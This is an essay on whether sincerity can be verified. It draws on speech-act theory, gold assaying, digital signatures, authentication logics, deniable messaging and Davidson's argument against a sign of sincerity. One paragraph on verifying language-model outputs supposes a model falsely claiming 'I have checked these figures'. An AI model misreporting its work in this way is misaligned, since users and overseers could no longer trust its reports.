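# Can It Be Verified That a Speaker Means What They Say?

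## What it is to mean what you say, and what it is to verify something

To mean what you say is to have the state of mind that your words express. A baker who says that the bread is fresh means it if she believes that it is fresh, and a friend who promises to return a book means it if he intends to return it. Nobody else can observe these states directly, yet people rely on judgments about them when they lend money, convict defendants and forgive each other. Philosophers of language, psychologists, economists and, more recently, researchers who study language models (computer programs that produce text) have all asked whether a hearer can do better than take the speaker's word, and whether any check on sincerity deserves to count as verification, as weighing a metal bar does.

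Suppose Ana owes Ben money and is late paying him. On Monday she emails him one sentence, under her digital signature: "I am sorry, and I will repay you by Friday." Ben may wonder whether Ana really sent it. He can check the signature, a code that only someone with Ana's secret key could have attached. He may also wonder whether she will pay by Friday, and he will find out then. Whether she means what she wrote is a separate question. Ana could mean every word and still fail to pay because her bank freezes her account on Thursday. She could also mean none of it and pay in full because her brother hears of the debt and stands over her while she makes the transfer. So even after being paid, Ben would not know what she had in mind on Monday.

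### The state of mind that the words express

John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* classifies the acts people perform in speaking, such as asserting, ordering, promising and apologising, partly by the psychological state each expresses. Asserting something expresses a belief in it, promising expresses an intention to do what is promised, and apologising expresses regret. Searle calls the expressed state the act's sincerity condition. A speaker can express a state without having it, as in a lie. He noted that ordinary grammar reflects the link between act and state. "I promise to come but I do not intend to" sounds wrong, though it contains no contradiction, while "I promised to come but did not really intend to" is a normal thing to confess.

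Searle had already drawn up a longer list of conditions for promises in his book *Speech Acts*. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev 2019) sets out and criticises these conditions. For Ana's promise to be free of defects, she must be speaking of a future act of her own. Ben must prefer that she pay, and she must believe that he does. It must not be obvious to both of them that she would pay anyway. She must intend to pay (the sincerity condition), and she must intend her words to put her under an obligation (the essential condition).

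Ana may not intend to pay. Searle held that an insincere promise is still a promise, and to allow for this he weakened the sincerity condition, so that the speaker need only intend her words to make her responsible for intending to do what she promises. Ogleznev argues that a speaker who doesn't intend to do what she says has not promised. Searle's view fits Ben's situation better, because on Ogleznev's view Ben could not tell whether Ana had promised him anything until he knew whether she intended to pay, and Ana could escape the obligation by admitting that she never did.

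Ogleznev makes a better point with a case from the linguist Inge Egner, who studied promising in some West African cultures. There a guest may say "I will come to the ceremony" when he and the host both know that he will not. The words show regard for the host, neither of them treats the words as binding, and the question of sincerity does not arise. So Ben has to know what Ana's words express under their shared conventions before he can ask whether she means them.

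Her apology is harder for him to verify than her promise. In Searle's scheme, an apology takes for granted that Ana paid late and expresses regret about it, without describing the world or undertaking to change it. He can check on Friday whether she has paid, but the apology gives him no such date for checking her regret. The apology and the promise can also differ in sincerity, since Ana may be sorry and not plan to pay, or plan to pay and feel no regret.

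### Sincere, genuine and authentic

When people say that someone meant it, they mean more than that the speaker had the belief or the intention. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *Authentic Speech and Insincerity*, separates two requirements. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. It is genuine if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it as a result of the utterance, and fake if the speaker has no such aim. Unnsteinsson calls an assertion that is both sincere and genuine authentic.

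His cases show that either half can fail alone. An actress on stage tells a fellow actor, "I am your mother." She happens to be his mother and is desperate to keep it from him. She believes the line but does not want him to believe it, so it is sincere and fake. An ordinary lie is the reverse, because the liar disbelieves the words but wants the hearer to accept them. Both halves fail when a defendant denies a crime in front of a jury that already knows he did it, because he neither believes the denial nor is trying to persuade anyone of it. Unnsteinsson calls only this double failure "inauthentic", so on his usage an ordinary lie is neither authentic nor inauthentic.

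He works out the distinction for assertions and commands, but only sketches how it might apply to promises and apologies. For instance, he leaves open whether an apology is insincere because the speaker lacks regret, because she does not believe that she feels any, or both. The distinction extends fairly easily to Ana's case if being genuine means wanting Ben to take her apology as an apology and her promise as a promise.

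Suppose Ana does not intend to pay and writes only to stop Ben's phone calls until she has left town. Her email is genuine, because she wants him to believe it, but it is insincere. Now suppose instead that Ana and Ben have a running joke of sending each other grovelling letters from imaginary debtors, and that she sends the sentence as the latest of these, expecting him to laugh. The email is not genuine, and if Ben gets the joke, he should not rely on it. Ana is still sincere, because she does regret the delay and intends to pay on Thursday as a surprise.

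Sincerity is the harder of the two to check, because liars need to hide what they are doing. People who are joking, acting or quoting usually want their audience to notice, and they rely on the stage, their tone or the history of the joke to make it clear. Most of the evidence on whether speakers can be shown to mean what they say is therefore about sincerity.

Both words have other uses. In *Sincerity and Authenticity*, the critic Lionel Trilling took sincerity to be a "congruence between avowal and actual feeling", which is close to Searle's idea. He used authenticity for a more demanding way of being true to oneself, which even a person who sincerely plays the part of a sincere person can fail to achieve. Ana might be leading a life that is not really hers and still mean what she writes about Friday. Cryptographers call a message authentic when it comes from the claimed sender and nobody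 has altered it. That property is better called proof of origin, and Ana's email has it whether or not she is lying.

Sincerity is also different from truth. Jewellers call a piece underkarated when it contains less gold than its stamp indicates. Mercer (1992), in *Methods for Determining Gold Content of Jewelry Metals*, defines the practice to include both people who misstate the gold content knowingly and people who do so unknowingly. Suppose a jeweller buys a ring from a supplier she trusts, reads the 14-karat stamp and tells a customer that the ring is 14-karat gold, when it is in fact 10-karat. Her statement is false but sincere. Suppose her neighbour believes that his own rings are underkarated but tells his customers that they aren't. If he is wrong about the rings, his statement is true but insincere. A laboratory could measure the gold content of every ring they sell, but the results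 wouldn't show which of them had been insincere.

### How to test a gold bar

A laboratory can at least establish whether an object is gold. The simplest test uses weight and volume to find the object's density, since gold is much denser than most metals. According to legend, as Mercer retells it, King Hiero of Syracuse asked Archimedes whether his new crown was the fine gold he had ordered, and Archimedes realised he could find its volume from the water it displaced. The modern version weighs the object in air and again in water. The difference between the two readings depends on the object's volume, and dividing the weight in air by that difference gives the density relative to water.

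A standard central bank gold bar weighs 12.5 kilograms. Pure gold has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so a pure bar would occupy about 648 cubic centimetres. The same weight of silver would occupy nearly 1,200, a difference any buyer with a measuring tank would notice.

The same weight of tungsten needs 649. Dong and Liu (2026), in *An Absolute Acoustic Readout of Plate Wave Speed for Bullion Authentication*, put the difference in density between gold and tungsten at 0.3%. When they weighed fine silver coins in water, they measured a density 0.65% above the handbook value, which they attributed to a small error in measuring volume. An error of that size on a gold bar would be more than twice the difference between gold and tungsten. According to Fastmarkets' *Beware tungsten posing as gold, warns anti-counterfeiting bureau*, tungsten is counterfeiters' metal of choice, and with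 some gold plating it passes all the cheap tests that leave the bar intact.

Bullion dealers and banks responded by measuring something else as well. Sound travels about twice as fast in tungsten as in gold. The London Bullion Market Association describes the method in LBMA's *Ultrasonic Probe and Display*: a probe on top of the bar sends a pulse down and times the echo from the bottom, and an echo from anywhere in between probably indicates a pore or a foreign body. Most London vaults installed such equipment in the early 2000s, when the market was worried about tungsten inserts. (People had found a few in small bars, and none in the large bars that central banks keep.)

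Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2013), tests each gold bar in three ways. Precision scales weigh it to a thousandth of a gram, X-rays show what its surface is made of, and ultrasound examines the interior, which the X-rays do not reach. The bank also reported that its staff compared the bars with its own lists when it brought gold home from vaults abroad. That comparison checks which bar it is, much as Ana's signature shows whose key signed the email, but a bar that matches the list could still contain tungsten.

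### Four marks of verification

It is possible to draw from this practice a list of what separates verification from a mere reason for confidence. The list is a yardstick made for the present question, and no official standard stands behind it. A check on some property verifies that property to the extent that it has these four marks:

1. Anyone with the means can repeat the check.
2. It has a known error rate.
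3. Someone has tested it against cases in which they knew the right answer independently.
4. It still works when a faker knows how it works.

If a second examiner repeats a test, the result no longer depends on trusting the first. Mercer tested her four methods on ten samples of gold alloy, from 8 to 24 karat. The Massachusetts laboratory that made the samples had analysed their composition, and the assay office at Goldsmiths' Hall in London then analysed them again, so neither had to trust the other's analysis.

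A yes-or-no test has two error rates: the share of good bars it rejects and the share of fakes it passes. A buyer needs to know both, because a test could keep one rate low by letting the other rise. If Ben had a test for Ana, he would likewise want to know how many honest debtors it classifies as liars and how many liars it classifies as honest.

The samples of known composition were meant to give Mercer right answers to check her measurements against, but such answers can easily be wrong. She compared the densities she measured in water with densities she had calculated from the known compositions. Most did not match, eight of the ten measurements pointed to less gold than the samples contained, and she judged weighing in water the least suitable of the four methods. But her calculation, as she describes it, multiplies each metal's share of the weight by that metal's density. This overstates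 the density of an alloy, because the less dense metal takes up a larger share of the volume than of the weight. For a 14-karat alloy of gold and copper, her method gives about 15.0 grams per cubic centimetre, while adding up the volumes properly gives 13.0. Mercer expected about 14.9 for her yellow 14-karat sample and measured 13.0, so her measurement was probably right and her expected value wrong.

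Tungsten shows why the fourth mark belongs on the list. Weighing in water is repeatable and well understood, and it worked as long as fakers used silver or copper. It fails against a faker who knows that tungsten matches gold's density. Adding ultrasound catches tungsten fakes because sound travels much faster in tungsten than in gold. Dong and Liu calculate wave speeds of 2,240 metres per second in a gold plate and 4,813 in a tungsten one. Ana is harder to test than gold, because a counterfeiter finishes his work before the bar is tested, while Ana can read whatever Ben reads about catching liars and change what she does during the test.

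None of this gives certainty, even about gold. Mercer found that none of the four methods reliably came within the three parts per thousand that American law allowed. X-rays stop tens of micrometres below the surface. The bureau that Fastmarkets quotes considered a result conclusive only after someone had drilled a core out of the bar and analysed it, and a core shows only the metal where the drill went. Dong and Liu also examined five coins of doubtful origin, but described them only as consistent with steel or with brass and declined to identify the metal.

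Central banks still hold and trade gold, because the remaining risk is small and they know roughly how large it is. If Ben insisted on certainty about Ana's intention, he would be holding her to a standard that no gold bar in Frankfurt meets. He can reasonably ask whether any test of her sincerity has the four marks to anything like the degree that the tests of gold do.

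## What cryptography can prove about a message

Whenever Ben checks Ana's signature, he runs a test that comes close to having all four marks. The arithmetic shows what he learns when the check succeeds, and why he would learn no more about what she had in mind from a stronger signature.

### How a signature works

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, describe the parts of a signature scheme. A key generation algorithm produces a matching public and secret key. A signing algorithm produces a signature from a message and the secret key. A verification algorithm uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for the message.

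RSA, a scheme named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is easy to follow with small numbers. Its arithmetic is modulo n, which means it keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number n.

1. Key generation. Ana picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. She chooses 3 as her public exponent and needs a private exponent that undoes it. The product of the two exponents has to leave 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 to herself.
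2. Signing. She turns her message into a number, say 4, and raises it to the power 7. The result is 16,384, which leaves 16 modulo 33. Her signature is 16.
3. Verifying. Ben cubes the signature. 16 cubed is 4,096, which leaves 4 modulo 33, and 4 is the message. If someone had changed the message to 5 on its way to him, the numbers would not match.

Anyone can break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and working out the 7. Real keys use values of n with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. But RSA in this bare form is weak even when n is enormous. A forger can pick the signature first, say 2, and cube it to get 8, the message for which that signature is valid. He can't choose the message this way, and it will probably be gibberish.

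He can do more harm if Ana is willing to sign things for him. Suppose he wants her signature on 20, which she would refuse to give. He asks her to sign 4 and 5, which look harmless, and gets back 16 and 14. The product of two RSA signatures is a signature on the product of the two messages, so he multiplies 16 by 14, gets 26 modulo 33, and has her valid signature on 20. Practical systems block both tricks by using a hash function to reduce the message, whatever its length, to a short, scrambled fingerprint, and then signing the fingerprint.

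### What unforgeable means

Before 1988, cryptographers often called a signature scheme secure without specifying what kind of attack it could withstand. Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier proposals and found that seven were open to an attack that let a forger recover the secret key or sign any message he liked. They therefore defined security against the strongest attacker they thought natural, one who knows the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages he chooses, picking each one after seeing the signatures on those before it. A notary is exposed to this attack because he signs more or less whatever people bring in. The attacker wins if he can then produce a valid signature on a single new message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning.

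They then built a scheme and proved that it meets this definition, on the assumption that factoring the product of two large primes is hard. Their proof shows how to turn any successful method of forgery into a method for factoring such numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. People trust the assumption because mathematicians have spent decades failing to find a fast method for ordinary computers, even though success would have made them famous.

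Given that assumption, a signature check does better on the four marks than any test of gold. Anyone with the public key can repeat it. It accepts every genuine signature and has a negligible chance of accepting a forgery. Ana can create as many known cases as she likes by generating keys and signing test messages. The definition also allows the faker to know everything about the method except the secret key. Ben can therefore verify that someone with access to Ana's secret key ran the signing algorithm on exactly this text.

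### From the key to Ana's mind

That doesn't yet show Ben that Ana is sincere. He first has to connect the key to her. Her signing key is a number stored on a device, and Leiken and Park (2025) point out in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court* that a thief who copies it can sign as well as she can. Her brother could also force her to sign. Ben also needs a reason to think that the public key is hers. Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, proposed a system in which a central office checks each user's identity and signs a statement linking her details to her public key, so Ben would have to trust the office's staff as well as the mathematics.

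He then has to link the person to the text. Ana reads words on a screen, but her device signs a string of bits, and she cannot see whether the two match. A malicious program could show her "by Friday" and sign "by Christmas". Hoepman (2023), in *Is There Really An Authenticity Crisis?*, lists what must hold in practice: the device must keep the key private, sign only when the user tells it to, and sign exactly what it shows the user. Much email is signed without the sender's involvement, because under a common standard called DKIM the mail server signs whatever leaves its domain.

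Better engineering can narrow both of these gaps, but not the gap between the text and Ana's mind. Suppose she reads the right sentence and signs it freely on a secure device. The signing algorithm takes her message, her key and, in some schemes, a random number as inputs, but not her intentions. Her signature on the message 4 is 16 whether she plans to pay on Friday or leave town on Thursday, so no analysis of the number can tell these cases apart. Adding "and I sincerely mean this" to the email would only give her a longer text to sign, which she would sign just as readily if she were lying.

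Hoepman also asks what a signature on an online message would mean, since people might sign a post because they endorse it, like it or find it funny. He is commenting on a proposal by the computer scientist Bart Jacobs that everyone should sign what they post and that signing a forwarded message should count as endorsing it. Such a convention could settle what Ana's signature expresses, but not whether she means it. Similarly, Hardman notes in *Authenticity vs. Veracity* that a notary who witnesses an affidavit vouches for the document's origin but not for the truth of its contents.

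### A logic in which people believe what they say

There is a well-known formal system with a rule that leads from a message to the sender's belief. In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out to find errors in authentication protocols, the short exchanges by which computers establish that they are talking to each other and not to an intruder. Designers of these protocols kept making subtle mistakes. The logic keeps track of what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. With P and Q for participants and X for a statement, three of its rules matter here:

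- Message meaning: if P believes that a public key is Q's, and P sees X signed with the matching secret key, then P believes that Q said X.
- Nonce verification: if P believes that X is fresh, and that Q said X, then P believes that Q believes X.
- Jurisdiction: if P believes that Q is an authority on X, and that Q believes X, then P believes X.

A statement is fresh if nobody has sent it before the current exchange. Participants usually guarantee this by including a nonce, which is a timestamp or a number used only once, so that an intruder can't pass off a recorded message as new.

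Ben could apply these rules to Ana. He sends her a number he has just made up, 7302, and asks her to include it in her reply. She signs "7302: I intend to repay Ben by Friday." By the message-meaning rule, he may believe that Ana said this. The statement is fresh because it contains the new number, so the nonce-verification rule entitles him to believe that Ana believes she intends to repay him. Together, the two rules seem to let him infer her state of mind from her signature.

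They have done so only because Burrows and colleagues assumed honesty from the start. In their logic, "Q said X" means that Q sent X at some time and believed it then. Freshness shows only that the belief is not out of date. They stated openly that they modelled only the beliefs of "trustworthy parties" and made no attempt to handle an untrustworthy one, and they told users of the logic to make sure that participants believe the statements they send. This was reasonable for their purpose, because a server that hands out encryption keys is a program whose owners generally want the keys to work.

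Martín Abadi was soon dissatisfied with the assumption that participants are honest, meaning that they believe every message they send. In *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi and Tuttle (1991) observed that the nonce-verification rule is sound only under this assumption. Some good protocols violate it by requiring a participant to forward a message it has no reason to believe. Abadi and Tuttle also argued that honesty is not well defined in general, because the same protocol can be honest in one environment and dishonest in another. They added that the best formal definition they knew of sometimes picks out no set of honest behaviours and sometimes several.

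So they took belief out of both rules and introduced "Q says X", which means only that Q has sent X during the current exchange. In the revised logic, if Q said X and X is fresh, then Q says X. If Q is an authority on X and Q says X, then X is true.

When Ana says she intends to repay Ben by Friday, the revised jurisdiction rule lets him conclude that she has this intention only if he already assumes she is sincere. The rule requires him to treat her as an authority on her own intentions. She surely is one if anyone is, but in this logic, treating her as an authority means assuming that she has an intention if she says she has it, which amounts to assuming she is sincere. Abadi and Tuttle thought it might be quite appropriate to start a particular analysis by assuming that the participants trust each other's honesty, but they did not think that a logic should contain honesty as a basic principle.

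Later logics of this kind kept the word "honest" but gave it a meaning that a computer can satisfy, which is following the protocol. *A compositional logic for proving security properties of protocols*, by Durgin et al., includes an "honesty rule" for reasoning about what honest participants do. Suppose the protocol allows a certain encrypted reply only after a certain message has arrived. If an honest participant sent the reply, it must have received the message. This is a useful inference about what the participant did, and it requires no assumptions about what anyone believes.

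### Proving that you know a secret

Cryptography comes closest to verifying a state of the sender with proofs of knowledge, which let someone show that she knows a secret without revealing it. Schnorr's protocol is the standard example.

Everyone agrees on two primes, p and q, and on a base whose powers repeat after q steps modulo p. Schnorr asked for a p of at least 512 binary digits and warned that this might soon be too short. A small example uses p = 23, q = 11 and the base 2. Ana's secret s is 4, and her public key v is 2 to the power −4, which is 13 modulo 23 (because 16 × 13 = 208, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23). Recovering the secret exponent from the public key is called the discrete logarithm problem. Solving it takes seconds with these numbers, but cryptographers assume that it is infeasible with large ones.

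1. Ana picks a random number r = 6 and sends Ben x = 2⁶, which leaves 18 modulo 23. This is her commitment.
2. Ben sends a random challenge, e = 3.
3. Ana answers with y = r + s × e, which is 6 + 12 = 18, or 7 modulo 11.
4. Ben checks that 2 to the power y, times v to the power e, gives back her commitment. 2⁷ leaves 13 and 13³ leaves 12, and 13 × 12 = 156, which leaves 18.

Ben can't work out s from the 7 because he doesn't know r. An impostor who doesn't know s can pass by guessing the challenge in advance and building a commitment to match it, but if the challenge has t binary digits, the guess is right only once in 2ᵗ attempts on average.

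If Ben could rewind the conversation to the moment after Ana sent 18 and send 5 as his challenge instead, she would answer 6 + 20 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The challenge has gone up by 2, and the answer has gone from 7 to 4, which is a rise of 8 modulo 11. So twice the secret is 8, and the secret is 4. Ben can't rewind a real conversation, but the argument shows that anyone able to answer two different challenges to the same commitment has enough information to compute the secret. Schnorr proved more generally that if a method passes the test more than twice as often as guessing does, it can be used to compute the secret.

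Cryptographers later called this property special soundness. *Special Soundness Revisited* (2024) defines it for exchanges of this shape as the requirement that a witness can be computed efficiently from two accepted conversations with the same first message and different challenges. A witness is data that anyone can check against the public claim. In the example, the witness is the number 4, and anyone can check it by computing 2 to the power −4 and comparing the result with 13. Schnorr also turned the protocol into a signature scheme by replacing Ben's challenge with a hash of the commitment and the message, so a signature of this kind is evidence that the signer knew the key.

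Here, "knowing" the secret means only being able to compute it. Schnorr designed his protocol for smart cards, and a smart card can pass the test. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the prover understands or believes anything.

Ana cannot prove in the same way that she intends to pay. She would need a witness for "I intend to repay Ben by Friday" and a public procedure that accepts the right witness and rejects wrong ones, and no such procedure exists. She could produce a diary entry from Monday or a transfer she has drafted at the bank, but she could produce either while planning to leave town. Schnorr's protocol avoids this problem because Ben wants to establish that Ana has the number 4 itself, whereas she can have a document about an intention without having the intention. Rewinding doesn't help Ben either. If he could take Ana back to Monday and question her differently each time,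 he would collect more of her statements, but a competent liar's statements would match a sincere person's.

A proof of knowledge can establish that someone has data that passes a given check, but the check must be specified first. Even if the witness is in Ana's brain, Ben would need to know which brain states are intentions to pay, and that is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

### Messages that a sender can deny

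Ben can show Ana's signature to other people for years, which she may not want. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* gives the example of emails leaked from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose signatures made authorship impossible to deny.

Some messaging systems avoid this by design. In the simplest version, Ana and Ben share a secret key, and Ana attaches to her message a code that only someone with the key could compute. Ben knows that he did not write the message, so he knows that Ana did. A third party can't draw that conclusion, because Ben also has the key and could have written the message himself. (Burrows and colleagues' rule for shared keys likewise works only if the recipient did not send the message to himself.) Cryptographers call a protocol deniable if a judge cannot distinguish a real run of it from a simulated one. The protocol behind Signal and WhatsApp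 has a property of this kind.

Judges have taken very little notice of cryptographic deniability. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examined 140 Swiss court cases that used WhatsApp conversations as evidence. Only two involved a challenge to the messages' legitimacy, the judges accepted the evidence every time, and no case mentioned deniability. The paper also summarises an earlier study of 228 American cases, which found no argument based on cryptographic deniability either.

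Ordinary people are more open to the idea of deniability once somebody explains it. In an experiment that Collins and colleagues also describe, participants played jurors at a politician's bribery trial and saw a screenshot of an incriminating Signal conversation. When the defence only claimed that it was fake, 71% would have convicted. At most 26% would have convicted when cryptographers explained deniability, or when the app came with a tool for editing messages.

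Collins and colleagues conclude that deniability does not work in practice. They argue that Signal should either let users edit the messages stored on their phones or stop claiming that messages are deniable. Leiken and Park interpret the same record differently, and more convincingly. Courts have always relied on evidence that someone could have forged, such as letters, photographs and testimony, and the possibility of forgery alone is no reason to think a particular message is forged. The mathematical result that any transcript might be fake holds for a judge who sees only the transcript. Real judges also hear from witnesses and ask how the message came to light.

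Leiken and Park suggest replacing the question of deniability with one of credibility, which depends on three things:

- how long the system keeps messages by default
- how easily somebody could make a forgery
- how good a forgery has to be before the relevant audience believes it

That last threshold varies with who is speaking and what they have to gain. If a debtor produces a message releasing him from his debt and the creditor confirms it, her word is especially credible.

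All of this bears on whether Ana sent the message. A court convinced that she did could still wonder whether she meant it, and it would turn to much the same evidence, such as her incentives and the rest of her conduct. That evidence lacks the precision of a signature check and has no known error rate.

### Where a file came from, and which model wrote it

Provenance standards apply signatures to photographs, recordings and documents. The best known is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organisations. A camera, an editing program or an image generator attaches a signed record to the file. The record can include the device, the time, the edits and whether generative AI was involved, and it contains a hash that ties it to that file. Someone who checks the record learns that the holder of a certain key made these claims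 about this file, and that nobody has altered the file or the claims since.

The claims themselves could be false. If Ana recorded a video of herself promising to pay, a valid record from her camera would give Ben good reason to think the footage is not synthetic, although the camera would also sign synthetic footage filmed from a screen. The record would give him no reason to think she meant her promise.

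Camera makers, software companies and AI developers have begun to build such records into their products, but a missing record proves very little. Hoepman points out that people online mostly share excerpts and screenshots, which do not preserve the signature. He also worries that readers would treat unsigned material as untrue, which would marginalize anonymous speakers.

When the speaker is a language model, cryptography can prove more than which key signed the text. A company can publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The company then runs the model and produces a cryptographic proof that these weights, applied to this prompt with these random choices, give this output. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. The method resembles Schnorr's protocol, with the weights as the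 witness. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it is expensive for large models. Alternatively, a secure chip can sign a statement of which program it ran. This takes less computing, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A cryptographic proof of which computation produced a text would stop a company from charging for one model while running a cheaper one, or from quietly editing the answers. But if the model writes "I have checked these figures" when it has not, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the model wrote that sentence. The customer also needs the proof to cover the whole prompt, because otherwise the company could have included a hidden instruction to lie. If researchers had a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, a company could use the same kind of proof to show that it had run that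 test and reported the result accurately, but this would not make the test itself more reliable.

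## The argument that no sign can certify sincerity

A signing algorithm works the same way whatever the signer intends. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no mark in a language could show that a speaker means a sentence, either. Speakers would attach such a mark to a sentence only when they meant it, and Ben could look for it at the end of Ana's email. The logician Gottlob Frege had introduced something similar in 1879.

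### Frege's assertion sign

Frege wanted a notation that made every step of a proof explicit. One obstacle was that people use the same words whether they are putting a claim forward as true or only considering it. For example, someone might argue, "If Ana has the money, Ben can relax. Ana has the money. So Ben can relax." They say "Ana has the money" twice but assert it only the second time, because the first time it is part of a condition. The words must mean the same both times, or the conclusion would not follow. So asserting something must involve more than the meaning of the words. Frege wrote the sign ⊢ in front of the formulas he was asserting and left it off those he was only considering.

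He also observed that ordinary language has no word or sign whose function is simply to assert something. His own sign worked well in his proofs, where the only person using it had no reason to pretend.

### Actors and liars

Davidson objected in *Moods and performance* (1979) that if a language acquired a stronger form of assertion, actors, storytellers and jokers would immediately start using it. In *Communication and convention* (1985; Polish translation *Komunikacja i konwencje*, 1997), he gives the example of an actor in a scene with a fire. The part requires him to imitate, as convincingly as he can, someone warning others, so he shouts "Fire!" and tells people to look at the smoke. Then a real fire breaks out, and he shouts the same words at the audience in vain. Frege's assertion sign would not help him, because he would already have been using it in his performance.

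One might object that, by convention, a sign of sincerity doesn't count on stage. Davidson answers that such a convention could have a symbol too, meaning "I am only acting", and that no actor or director would use it.

He makes a separate and shorter argument about sincerity. There cannot be a conventional sign that a speaker believes what he says, because every liar would use it. Asserting is a public act, while a speaker can always hide whether he intends to tell the truth, and Davidson holds that no convention can tie the two together. The reasoning behind both arguments goes roughly as follows:

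1. Suppose a language has a conventional sign for "I mean this". Because it is conventional, every competent speaker knows it and can produce it at will.
2. If hearers treat the sign as proof of sincerity, they are more likely to believe a speaker who uses it.
3. Liars want their hearers to believe them. Actors want to look as though they mean their lines, and some jokers need their audience to take them seriously for a moment.
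4. All of them therefore have a reason to use the sign, and nothing stops them.
5. So the sign accompanies sincere and insincere utterances alike, and hearers cannot use it to tell them apart.

Suppose 80 of every 100 debtors who promise to repay Ben mean it. When the sign is new, all 80 use it, along with 2 of the 20 liars. About 98% of the promises that carry the sign are then sincere, and Ben starts to rely on it, which mostly helps the two liars. The other 18 liars notice this and start using the sign too. Now 80% of the promises that carry it are sincere, which is what Ben would have assumed without it.

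A conventional sign therefore fails the fourth mark of verification, that a check should still work when a faker knows how it works, because anyone who learns what the sign means also learns how to fake it. Liars don't depend on a coincidence like the one that helped counterfeiters of gold, who had a cheaper metal of almost exactly the same density.

### A mark that nobody else can forge

Cryptographers know how to prevent forgery, but the owner of an unforgeable sign can still use it to lie. Suppose a bank issues Ana a second signing key, and she promises to use it only on statements she means. The key protects Ben from other people who might sign in Ana's name, but not from Ana herself. If she signs a lie, the signature is still valid because the key is hers. A longer key or a safer chip would only make Ben more certain that Ana signed the statement.

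A secret can protect Ben from people who do not know it. Ana could agree with him on a code word that she will include only when nobody is forcing her to write. If her brother dictates an email without knowing about the word, Ben will see that it is missing and suspect that she was forced. This works because Ana and Ben are cooperating against the brother. No secret can protect Ben from Ana in the same way, because she can also use any mark of sincerity when she lies.

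### Oaths and words like "honestly"

People have tried many verbal marks of sincerity, and most have lost their force. "Very" comes from an Old French word for "true", and a very friend was once a true friend, but the word now only adds emphasis. People end letters to the tax office with "yours sincerely" or "yours truly". They say "honestly" when they complain about the weather, and if Ana had written "Honestly, I will repay you by Friday", Ben might have trusted her less. People wear such words out by exaggerating and being polite as well as by lying, so these words are only weak evidence for Davidson's explanation, although they show how easy it is to use a mark of sincerity without meaning it.

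Oaths are solemn, but a jury learns very little from hearing one, because every witness takes much the same oath, whether or not she is about to tell the truth. English courts once relied on oaths much more heavily. A defendant sued for a debt could often clear himself by swearing that he owed nothing, if he brought others, usually eleven, to swear that they believed him. Creditors' lawyers came to prefer other kinds of lawsuit that did not allow this, and Parliament abolished the procedure in 1833.

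An oath can still deter a speaker from lying if she fears divine punishment or prosecution for perjury. The deterrent is the punishment, though, and a speaker who fears neither can recite the words as easily as anyone else.

### Does assertion rest on a convention?

Davidson's main target was Michael Dummett, who held that assertion rests on a convention. Under this convention, hearers assume, except in special contexts, that a person who utters a statement intends to utter a true one. Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Someone could memorise the winning positions in every game and still not know what winning is if nobody had told her that players try to win. Similarly, a list of the conditions under which each sentence of a language is true would leave out the fact that people who make assertions aim at truth.

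Davidson replies that no act of speaking resembles winning closely enough. Players have to present themselves as wanting to win, the rules fully define what counts as winning, and people often play just to win. But people often utter sentences without wanting to say anything true, and uttering true sentences is never an end in itself. Someone who asserts something does present herself as believing it, but Davidson considers that part of what it is to assert something. He adds that even if everyone agreed on what makes an utterance an assertion, it wouldn't follow that a convention makes it one, just as it isn't a convention that horses have four legs, though everyone agrees that they do.

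Max Kölbel defends Dummett's side in *Literal force* (2009). He treats assertions, questions and orders as moves in a game-like activity governed by rules, and holds that the speaker's intentions are irrelevant to which move she has made. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, discusses how Kölbel handles a joke in which one colleague tells another over lunch that their stingy boss is going to make everyone eat packed lunches in the office and take the cost out of their pay. The joke works best if the listener briefly believes it. Kölbel says the joker did make an assertion, which ends up counting as a prank. Green replies that Kölbel cannot be describing the ordinary concept of assertion.

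The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for Ben. If Dummett and Kölbel are right, he can tell from Ana's words and their setting that she has promised to pay, without knowing her intentions. But that is because the convention applies whatever she intends, so it cannot also reveal what she intends. At a wedding, for example, a registrar who thinks the couple are making a terrible mistake marries them just as effectively as one who is delighted for them.

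Even the claim that conventions make the type of act public is open to doubt. The philosopher Petr Kotatko holds that an act depends on the intention the speaker counts as having in the context, whatever she actually intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, which describes his view, objects that it is hard to say when a convention is in force without referring to the speaker's state of mind. The hints that someone is joking can be subtle, and working out whether the convention applies seems no easier than judging her sincerity without one.

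### Seriousness and sincerity

Critics have also accused Davidson of confusing sincerity with seriousness. Seriousness, which is close to what Unnsteinsson calls being genuine, is something an ordinary liar has but an actor lacks. They argue that assertion requires only seriousness, and that people have many conventional ways to show they are not serious, such as putting on a costume or beginning with "once upon a time". A language that marks these exceptions doesn't need a sign for the normal case, so the lack of an assertion sign would not be evidence against assertion being conventional.

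This is a fair point about the actor. He has trouble warning the audience because he is in costume on a stage, and a stage manager could do better by turning up the lights and walking out in front of the curtain. (A playwright could write that into the play as well, but few theatres would risk it.)

The criticism is less fair when applied to what Davidson says about liars. He states explicitly that liars make assertions, and he gives a separate reason why no sign could expose them. Conventional marks of joking and acting don't help, because liars will avoid any mark of insincerity and use any mark of sincerity that works.

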